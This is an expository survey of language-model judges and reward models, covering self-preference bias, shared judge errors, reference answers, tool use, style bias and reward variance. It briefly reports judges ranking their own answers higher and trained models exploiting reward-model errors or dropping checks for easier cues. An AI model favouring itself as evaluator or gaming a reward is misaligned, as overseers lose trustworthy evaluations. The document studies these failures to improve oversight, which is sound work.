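All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did on average, by a mean of 1.22 positions. This bias was about the same (1.26) when judges received no grading criteria. Showing the models' names reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on a subset of 200 questions, so the bias didn't depend on the names being shown. In simulated consultations with patients, it was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

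We can also use the published biases and win rates to estimate where each judge placed its own answers. The last column divides the bias by the number of positions the answer could have risen.

| Judge | Average rank from the others | Average rank from itself | Bias (positions) | Share of possible rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | 83 |
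| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 18 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 13 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 5 |

Ansari and colleagues conclude that models' bias toward their own answers doesn't follow the quality of those answers, since Claude Opus 5 wrote the best ones and had only the fourth-largest bias. But its answers could rise by only about one position, and it ranked them nearly that much higher. As a share of the possible rise, the bias mostly increases with answer quality, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the main exception. This doesn't prove that better models are more biased, because an answer near the top needs only a small bias to reach first place.

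The study also doesn't establish how much of a judge's preference for its own answers is a mistake. A model that knows of a drug interaction will mention it in its answer and also reward answers that mention it. If the other seven models don't know about the interaction, the judge will rank its own answer higher than they do, and will be right to do so. The physicians' review of the answers is still incomplete.

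### Mistakes that two models share

Developers often deal with self-preference by choosing a judge that isn't among the models under test. This may not be enough if the judge makes the same mistakes as one of those models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are.

Accurate models often agree just by being right, so the measure, called CAPA, corrects for chance agreement in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

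κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. For questions with n options, the agreement expected from unrelated models is

c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. Then c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or 0.653. If they choose the same option on 80% of the questions, κ_p is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A value of 0 would mean that they agree no more than unrelated models would. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

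Nine judges graded 39 models' answers to exam questions without seeing answer options or reference answers. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen 2.5 7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the graded model's accuracy. The partial correlations between similarity and score were 0.35 to 0.45 for the four judges with 32 billion parameters or more and 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smaller ones. Shared mistakes may be enough to explain this, since a judge that checks each answer against its own will accept errors it would also make. That is a simpler explanation than Goel and colleagues' comparison to interviewers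 who favour applicants like themselves.

Similarity therefore had less influence on the larger judges' scores. But Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, because good models will all give the same correct answer to the affected questions and be marked wrong.

### When a panel of judges helps

A panel can reduce the effect of a judge favouring its own answers. Ansari and colleagues found a bias of 1.22 positions, which would raise the judge's own answer by only about 0.15 positions if eight judges' rankings were averaged. A panel is much less useful against mistakes that its members share.

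Suppose three judges accept or reject answers and the majority decides. Each judge is wrong on 20% of the answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or all three do:

3 × 0.20² × 0.80 + 0.20³ = 0.104

The panel halves the error rate. If each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but all three misjudge the same 15% of answers and their other errors are independent, the panel is wrong 15.8% of the time. The table adds two panels of stronger judges.

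| Panel | Each judge's error rate (%) | Answers that fool all three (%) | Majority's error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judges, independent errors | 20 | – | 10.4 |
| Weaker judges, mostly shared errors | 20 | 15 | 15.8 |
| Stronger judges, independent errors | 10 | – | 2.8 |
| Stronger judges, mostly shared errors | 10 | 9 | 9.0 |

Shared errors also make a unanimous verdict less trustworthy. Among the weaker judges, about 1.5% of unanimous verdicts are wrong if errors are independent, but about 17% if errors are mostly shared.

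Real panels look more like the ones with shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a panel of three fast models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with Perplexity's Decider, a decision model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The comparison used the Decider's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human ratings, 84 in all. The panel's median verdict repeated 73 of them. Individually, the three judges gave the Decider's wrong answer in 86.5% of their verdicts, compared with the 47.9% expected if errors were independent. For Jev, another decision model, the panel repeated 82 of 84 errors.

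Stronger, more expensive models from the same three companies still repeated the Decider's confident errors in 79.8% of their verdicts. No panel that Rao and Callison-Burch tested was significantly more accurate than its best single member. The strict three-family panel in Zhou's self-training study likewise accepted only slightly fewer wrong answers than its best member.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors. The ratings cover matters such as the quality of essays and conversations, and people often disagreed about them. Several people had rated the same item in 72 of the Decider's confident errors, and they were unanimous on only 5. In the same data, one answer said that an SD card needs no power supply. Two of three human raters called it entirely accurate, so the judges that marked it down were counted as wrong.

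Medical chatbot replies provide a cleaner test, because the physicians agreed on all 12 of the Decider's confident errors that the researchers sampled. The three judges repeated the Decider's answer in 44% of their verdicts, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were independent. The overlap remains but is much smaller than on the seven sets of ratings.

### Rarer errors that are more alike

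The evidence suggests that more capable models make fewer errors as judges and that their remaining errors are more alike. For a single judge, the drop in errors seems to matter more. In the swap test on factual questions, 173 wrong answers from Qwen 2.5 3B qualified for the comparison, and the model voted for its own answer in 54% of those cases, or about 93. Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 62% of cases, but only 50 of its wrong answers qualified, so it made about 31 such votes.

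Shared mistakes can cancel much of what a panel gains from stronger judges. In the invented example, a panel of three stronger judges with mostly shared errors is wrong 9.0% of the time, only slightly less than the 10.4% for three weaker judges with independent errors. None of these studies isolates knowledge as the cause. Capable models may make similar mistakes because they learned from much the same text or from one another's outputs. The Decider's training data, for example, include labels written by an OpenAI model closely related to one of the three judges.

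Choosing judges from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. A developer can check by having each candidate judge grade a sample with trusted labels and counting how often the judges make the same mistakes. A somewhat weaker judge may be worth adding to a panel if it correctly grades items that the strongest judge gets wrong.

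## Whether supplying the missing knowledge repairs a judge

The most direct way to test whether missing knowledge limits a judge is to give the same judge the information it lacks. If missing knowledge was the main problem, its verdicts should improve.

How to interpret an improvement depends on whether the judge could have learned the supplied information in training. A judge checking a summary of a company's internal report can't know what the report says, however good its training was, so an improvement from supplying the report shows only that judges need to see it. A judge checking the year of a famous treaty could know the answer, and a better model probably would, so an improvement from supplying the year is stronger evidence that a more knowledgeable model would judge better.

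### Showing the judge the source text

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, whose authors work at the company Hosho, tests judges with and without the source text for an answer, using otherwise identical prompts. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. The judge found nothing wrong with this reply in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

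The main comparison used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people labelled whether a document supports each claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but the three judges' balanced accuracies differed by at most 0.022 without the document.

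No judge could know this material in advance, since even a true claim may have no support in a particular document. The result therefore shows that a better model won't make up for withholding the document, but not that a judge's own knowledge is unimportant. Even with the document, the judges got about a fifth of the verdicts wrong, so missing information wasn't their only problem.

The judge does almost as well with only the relevant part of the source as with all of it. In a test on 166 answers, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the text. With only those sentences, the judge found 90.8% of the errors that people had marked, against 92.7% with the whole source, and raised slightly more false alarms. Irrelevant material made the judge worse. Showing it the source for a different question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with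 7.5 with the right source.

The researchers recorded numerical predictions before running their experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 got the direction right, but only 32 met the criterion for success. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't check when they were written. Most of the quantitative predictions from the paper's theory failed, so its measurements are better supported than its explanations. The LLM-AggreFact scores are among the best supported because they come from comparing verdicts directly with human labels.

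### Answers that depend on thousands of records

A judge given relevant material may still not have enough information to answer a question. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested this with 755 questions about solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystalline materials. One might ask for the median efficiency of all cells made in a certain way. The researchers calculated the answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices, so a judge is very unlikely to know them already.

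Six systems answered every question, and 20.4% of their 4,530 answers were correct. Three judges graded the answers under three conditions: with only the question and answer, with the material the system had retrieved, and with the calculated answer as a reference. The balanced accuracies in the table follow from the published error rates.

| Judge | Kappa, no help | Kappa, retrieved material | Kappa, reference | Balanced accuracy, no help | Balanced accuracy, retrieved material | Balanced accuracy, reference |
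|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.576 | 0.982 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.673 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.621 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The retrieved material made Claude slightly stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For most systems, the material was at most eight passages, too few to confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. The weaker judges improved a little, perhaps because the passages helped them spot mistakes that Claude could already recognise.

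One of the six systems could query the database directly. Without help, Claude accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers, compared with 26.0% when Claude saw the queries and their results, and 0.8% with the reference. Seeing the queries also made Claude reject more right answers, but its balanced accuracy on this system rose from about 0.69 to 0.75. Claude noticed, for example, that one query calculated a mean instead of a median, and that another mixed lead-free tin cells with cells containing both tin and lead. Finding these mistakes took some knowledge of statistics and chemistry, which the queries didn't provide.

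Even Qwen3-8B judged better with the reference than Claude did without it. Similarly, in *No Free Labels*, a small model with human references had outperformed GPT-4o. But when both judges had the reference, Qwen3-8B still accepted 17.0% of wrong answers, while Claude accepted 0.1%. Comparing an answer with a reference takes some skill, even when the judge has all the knowledge it needs.

### Questions a better model could answer

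The Hosho researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 500 factual questions from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs right answers with invented ones. Without help, Llama 3.1 8B answered 31.6% of the questions correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6%. When Gemini saw only the question and a candidate answer, its balanced accuracy as a judge was 0.645. This rose to 0.852 when it also saw a relevant passage, and to 0.919 when it saw the right answer instead of the passage.

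Much of this gain may have come from correcting Gemini's false beliefs rather than filling gaps in its knowledge. When Gemini saw the question without the passage, it apparently checked candidates against its own answers, which were sometimes wrong. When it saw neither, it scored about 0.79, only about 0.06 below its score with the passage. This comparison is rough because the prompts also differed in wording.

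Part of the reference's advantage over the passage also comes from simple matching, since a right answer repeats the reference. Gemini wrongly rejected 4% of right answers when given the reference and 15% when given the passage. The difference was smaller for wrong answers: it caught 88% with the reference and 85% with the passage.

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) measured how much judges knew about the task they were grading, then added a reference answer and varied its position in the prompt. Across three languages, the judges tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding one changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings.

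That figure is the maximum, and it counts changed verdicts, not corrected ones. But on a sample of the answers, the new verdicts generally agreed with human judgments, so most of the changes were probably improvements. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample before relying on it without references. An earlier paper, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), found that once models saw the reference, they could accurately judge answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

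### References that leave out acceptable answers

A reference can be correct and still mislead a judge if other answers are also acceptable. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that human annotators considered factually correct but the dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

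These 26 cases were selected because the references had failed, so they exaggerate how often retrieved facts are needed. In a larger set of 624 answers, judges using the references accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones. An answer that matches the reference is therefore almost certainly right, but one that doesn't match may still be right.

The problem is worse for summaries, because accurate summaries of the same article can differ widely from each other. In the Hosho study, Gemini looked for factual errors in sentences from news summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 0.565 when it saw only the summary and 0.769 when it also saw the article. Adding a good human-written summary next to the article lowered its balanced accuracy to 0.618, and the share of correct sentences that it flagged as errors rose from 31% to 70%.

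This is probably because a human summary leaves out many true details. A sentence in the candidate summary that mentions one of them has no support in the reference, even though the article supports it. The researchers suggest that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test this explanation. The result comes from one judge and one dataset, although it held in two more runs.

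### When the reference contradicts what the judge believes

A reference can help only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) by giving 13 judges false references on four sets of factual questions. For each question, they wrote one candidate answer that matched the true reference and another that matched the false one. The judge was supposed to grade against whichever reference it saw, so with the false reference it should have accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.

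For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the false reference and the candidate answer were both Bing Russell. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, noted that the right answer was Shere Khan and marked the candidate incorrect, although it matched the reference.

Some false references were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. In the table of results for Natural Questions, the first two columns show how much accuracy fell when a false reference replaced the true one. The last column shows how often the judge accepted answers that matched a random false reference.

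| Judge | Fall, random reference (points) | Fall, plausible reference (points) | Matching answers accepted, random reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7 | 1.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.2 | 5.3 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 98.7 |

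Judges ignored the reference more often when they probably knew the fact well. Accuracy fell further on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones, and further when the false reference named a famous person than an obscure one. When the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy hardly changed. So the judges could compare two answers, but often didn't when the reference conflicted with their own answer.

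Models with more knowledge are not necessarily harder to correct. Larger models did not consistently do worse, and GPT-5 followed the false references almost perfectly. Its own answers disagreed with the true references on 351 of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, about as many as GPT-4o's (327), so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain why it followed the false ones. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also followed false references far more often than the ordinary version, which suggests that reasoning training matters more than size.

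Asking an ordinary model to reason was less effective. On science questions with random false references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 points with the standard prompt and 66.2 points when it reasoned first. With plausible false references, reasoning reduced the fall from 22.0 to 17.8 points. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the fall in both cases but didn't eliminate it.

Lee and colleagues treat ignoring the reference as a failure, because the judge was instructed to follow it. That is the right standard when the reference is correct and the judge's knowledge is out of date. But all the references in this test were false, and a developer with a faulty answer key might want the judge to flag the error, as GPT-4o did with the mistake about annuities in *No Free Labels*. GPT-5 would reproduce nearly every error in such a key, because it follows the reference.

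The more important case for repairing a judge is a true reference that contradicts a false belief, and Lee and colleagues' results there are encouraging. On the Natural Questions where a judge's own answer differed from the true reference, the judge graded about as accurately with that reference as it did when its own answer was used as the reference. These beliefs may have been weak, and some of the disagreements were close, such as "secularism" instead of "separationism" for the separation of church and state. Still, judges seem much more likely to accept a correction on a fact they don't know well than an absurd claim about a fact they know well.

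### Judges that can search the web

Developers often have no reference to supply, but they can let the judge look for information. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a system that splits an answer into factual statements and searches the web for evidence on each. A language model then uses the results to choose the better of two answers. The researchers tested the system on pairs of long factual answers after inserting errors into one answer in each pair.

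GPT-4o with a simple prompt chose the right answer in 63% of the pairs, and adding the search system raised this to 81%. When a more detailed prompt told it to write its own answer first, GPT-4o scored 78% without search and 80% with it. The search system made its decisions in the same way in both cases, so the gains of 18 and 2 points differed almost entirely because the two judges had different scores without search.

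So GPT-4o could get most of the apparent benefit of searching from knowledge it already had. Search should help more with recent or obscure facts, which a model is less likely to know, but this experiment doesn't test such facts separately. Even with search results, the model still has to decide whether a web page supports a statement and which errors matter most. Findeis and colleagues conclude that tools for searching and running code help in many cases, but not all.

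### Judges that can run code

Code can give a judge a result it would struggle to work out in prose. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that asked for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter "O". Qwen3-8B, counting without code, got 23 for one response and 20 for the other, and chose the wrong response. A version trained to use code counted 58 and 60, and also found that the second response wasn't entirely in capitals.

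Simply giving small models access to the tool helped them little. The table shows how often judges picked the correct answer from a pair, averaged over five sets of tasks covering mathematics, science, programming, exam questions and instruction following.

| Judge | No code (%) | With code, no extra training (%) | Trained to judge with code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4 | 60.8 | 76.3 |
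| Qwen3-8B | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.8 | 78.0 | – |

On another instruction-following benchmark, access to code lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 61.3% to 52.5%. Gemini, a stronger model, gained about three points on the five sets of tasks without extra training, so the benefit depends on whether the model can write suitable code and interpret the result.

The gains in the last column come from both practice at judging and practice at using code. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues trained other judges on the same data with code disabled. The judges with code did better on reasoning and instructions, while those without it did slightly better on chat and safety. Using code therefore helps beyond judge training alone, but mainly where a program can check the answer.

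### When supplied knowledge can replace the judge's own

A correct reference answer comes closest to replacing the judge's knowledge when a question has one right answer, but it also replaces some of the judge's reasoning. Without one, even a model that had memorised every device record in the perovskite study would still have to calculate the medians.

A source text or search result supplies less of what the judge needs to know. The judge still has to find the relevant part, interpret it and connect it to the answer, and models differ in how well they do this. In another experiment by the Hosho researchers, Llama 3.1 8B revised its answers to HaluEval questions after receiving comments from one of two judges, both of which had seen the same supporting text. Comments from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the share of correct answers by 15.7 points, while comments from Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it by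 1.3 points, which could be chance.

Developers can therefore use a cheaper judge for questions with one correct answer if they have reliable references and check that the judge follows them. For open-ended work, they should give the judge the source and the requirements instead of one example of a good answer. A stronger judge is still worth considering for open-ended work because it may use the same material better.

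## What knowledge does for reward models

A prompted judge can get knowledge it lacks from its prompt, but a reward model usually sees only a question and an answer, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. That knowledge may still have little effect on the score it gives.

### How training turns a language model into a reward model

A language model's last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. They then train the model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns two scores r₁ and r₂ into a probability:

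P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The reward model's probability that one answer is preferred to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

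Training therefore rewards whatever predicts the raters' choices. Suppose raters pick the correct answer 73% of the time when two answers are equally polished, and the polished answer 82% of the time when two are equally correct. The scores that fit these choices add 1 for correctness and 1.5 for polish. A correct but plain answer then scores 0.5 less than a wrong but polished one, and the formula gives it only a 38% chance of being preferred. A developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer will choose the wrong one from every such pair.

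Even if the base model can tell which answer is correct, training gives correctness little weight when raters seldom check facts, because correctness then predicts few of their choices. The same can happen with careful raters if the correct answers in the training pairs are usually also the polished ones, since polish alone then predicts most of the choices.

### Separating substance from style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested how far style can override substance. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the statement wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. A longer version of the wrong statement scored 4.66.

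The benchmark covers chat, mathematics, programming and safety. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question, which differ only in style. The best reward model of the time, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly in 89.0% of comparisons when the right answer was more elaborate, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. In that last case, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

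The model's knowledge was the same in all three conditions, so style accounts for the fall from 89.0% to 46.6%. But the model still chose wrongly in a quarter of the comparisons with matching styles, so style wasn't the only problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward, a much larger reward model, scores correctness and length separately, but this was not enough to reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones in mathematics and programming, where their correctness scores still overlapped heavily.

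### Merging a reward model with a specialist

If a reward model lacks ability in mathematics, adding that ability should improve its scores. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, did this without collecting any new preferences. They took a reward model built from LLaMA 2 7B and a mathematics model built from the same starting point, and averaged their weights:

merged weight = 0.35 × specialist's weight + 0.65 × reward model's weight

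If a weight is 0.20 in the specialist and 0.10 in the reward model, it is 0.135 in the merged model. The merged model keeps the reward model's scoring layer and needs no further training.

The table shows how often each version chose the better answer on RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs. For the last column, the reward model picked one of 16 answers to each GSM8K school mathematics problem. The control in the bottom row received extra training on a small set of mathematics preferences instead of being merged.

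| Reward model | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Chat (%) | Safety (%) | GSM8K, best of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.2 | 78.9 | 95.8 | 44.6 | 35.3 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 95.8 | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH (mathematics) | 85.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| Merged with a programming model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 96.1 | 43.9 | – |
| Extra preference training | 68.7 | 79.1 | 94.7 | 44.4 | 35.2 |

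Merging a reward model with models specialized in mathematics or programming improved its scores in those subjects and left its chat and safety scores almost unchanged. The mathematics models helped more in mathematics than the programming model did. Because the specialists had learned to solve problems, not to compare answers, this is unusually direct evidence that ability in a subject can cause better judging.

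The pattern is less clear in programming, where the mathematics models helped about as much as the programming specialist. They may have contributed careful reasoning useful in both subjects as well as mathematical knowledge. The gains were smaller when the reward model had to pick from real attempts. With a second reward model, built from Mistral 7B, merging raised mathematics accuracy on RewardBench from 55.0% to 85.0% but GSM8K accuracy only from 44.2% to 46.6%. Some of the RewardBench gain may therefore depend on features of its answer pairs. The researchers tested only 7-billion-parameter models and did not use the merged versions to train another model.

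Members of the same group later merged a text-only reward model with a model that reads images, so that the reward model could process images too (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*). On a test of answers about pictures, the two models scored 38.9% and 42.9% separately, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best merged version scored 59.7%, but only 44.5% without the pictures, so the improvement depended on the added ability to process images.

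Both projects needed two models derived from the same model. *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer* (2026) removes this requirement and works in the opposite direction, transferring a reward model's behaviour into a general language model from a different generation.

### The base model and the choice of training pairs

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with 1,865 questions in six areas. In most areas, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Questions in the "ties" area have several equally good answers, such as different colours of the rainbow, and the model has to score all of them above the wrong ones.

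The researchers also trained their own reward models from different base models on the same preferences. This shows how much the base model matters.

| Base model | Factuality (%) | Mathematics (%) | Average of six areas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training | 72.0 | 61.2 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 61.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
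| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 81.3 | 69.9 | 76.1 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama gave a better reward model for factuality than the smaller ones, as we would expect if larger models store more facts. In mathematics, the small Qwen model did as well as the large Llama. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and this strength apparently carried over to the scores. (There are only 183 mathematics questions, so the difference of 1.7 points between them means little.)

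Instruction training raised the Llama 8B reward model's average score by about eight points but barely changed its mathematics score. The largest gain was on ties, from 54.1% to 76.4%. Much of what makes a base model suitable for reward modelling is therefore neither factual knowledge nor skill in mathematics.

The choice of training pairs can matter more than the size of the base model. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 75.4% on factuality after training on the Tulu preference set, but 62.5% after training on the Skywork set. This 13-point difference is almost twice the gain from moving to the 70B model. The base model's knowledge was the same in both cases, but the reward model made better use of it after training on Tulu. However, GPT-4o chose the preferred answers in Tulu and also helped label the factuality questions, so some of the advantage may come from agreeing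 with GPT-4o.

The best reward models in the 2025 ranking were not the most knowledgeable. The table compares some of the top models with an earlier Skywork model.

| Model | Type | Average (%) | Factuality (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 89.8 |
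| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 73.1 | 69.9 | 62.8 |

The two Skywork models share a base model, yet the newer one scored 15 points higher in both factuality and mathematics. Better reward training must account for most of this gain, although that training may also have taught the model some facts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly knows more than an 8-billion-parameter model, but it scored nine points lower on factuality. One possible reason is that more than half of the factuality questions include answers from models that were told to insert subtle errors. Malik and colleagues found that reward models caught these errors more easily than natural ones, so the small model may have recognised signs of tampering without knowing the facts. Gemini leads in mathematics, and spotting tampering is less likely to close that gap because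 a judge like Gemini can work through the problem before it answers.

### Scoring at once or reasoning first

An ordinary reward model gives its score without writing anything, so it can't work through a long calculation. Newer reward models write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, much as a judge does, but developers train them for the task. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds on RM-Bench.

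| Model | Reasons first? | Chat (%) | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Safety (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | No | 71.8 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 94.3 | 70.5 |
| RM-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Yes | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained by Wang and colleagues | Yes | 74.9 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 87.1 |

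The reasoning models lead by more than 30 points in mathematics but by only a few in chat, where most errors are factual. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning helps judges most when they can work out the answer.

Part of the lead comes from newer base models and better training data. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports 82.6% on RM-Bench for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which gives a score without reasoning. Reasoning also needs a capable model. In *Think Twice* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model JudgeLRM averaged 64.3% on three benchmarks, below even the weaker scoring models.

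A model that reasons before choosing can still learn to rely on style. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response a human expert preferred. The expert and o3 noticed that the other response exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. But o3-mini praised the preferred response's emojis and "Under 100 Characters" label without checking the length.

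The researchers measured what share of the human experts' reasons a model also gave. Training Qwen3-30B only to make the right choice lowered this share from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When training also rewarded the model for giving the experts' reasons, the share of experts' reasons it matched rose to 37%, and its accuracy on RM-Bench was 87.1% instead of 84.9%. A model can have good reasons that the experts didn't list, so a low share doesn't prove its reasons are bad. But the fall during training suggests that the model stopped making checks it could already make, because easier cues were enough to predict the choices.

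### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Developers mostly want a reward model for training another model, and accuracy alone doesn't determine how well that works. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the spread of the scores also matters. They measure it by the variance of the scores given to the answers that the model in training is likely to produce:

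reward variance = average of (score − mean score)²

Suppose a model gives a right and a wrong answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both are perfectly accurate, because accuracy depends only on whether the right answer scores higher. The variances of their scores are 0.0001 and 0.16. Training makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score is above the mean. The right answer is 0.01 above the mean with the first reward model and 0.4 above it with the second, so the first pushes the model towards the right answer only a fortieth as strongly.

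Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be slower than training with an inaccurate one that clearly separates a few good answers from the rest.

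They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality of an answer. To make a reward model that was perfectly accurate but poor for training, they squeezed ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, which gave a variance of 0.111. Training with this version improved the true quality of Pythia's answers more slowly than training with a reward model that had a variance of 0.630 but ranked only 66% of pairs of Pythia's answers correctly. All the reward models used the same overall scale, so the difference in variance wasn't just a difference in units.

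Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training. The benefits of an inaccurate reward model level off sooner, and true quality can fall as the trained model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. After one pass through the data, improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of them artificial.

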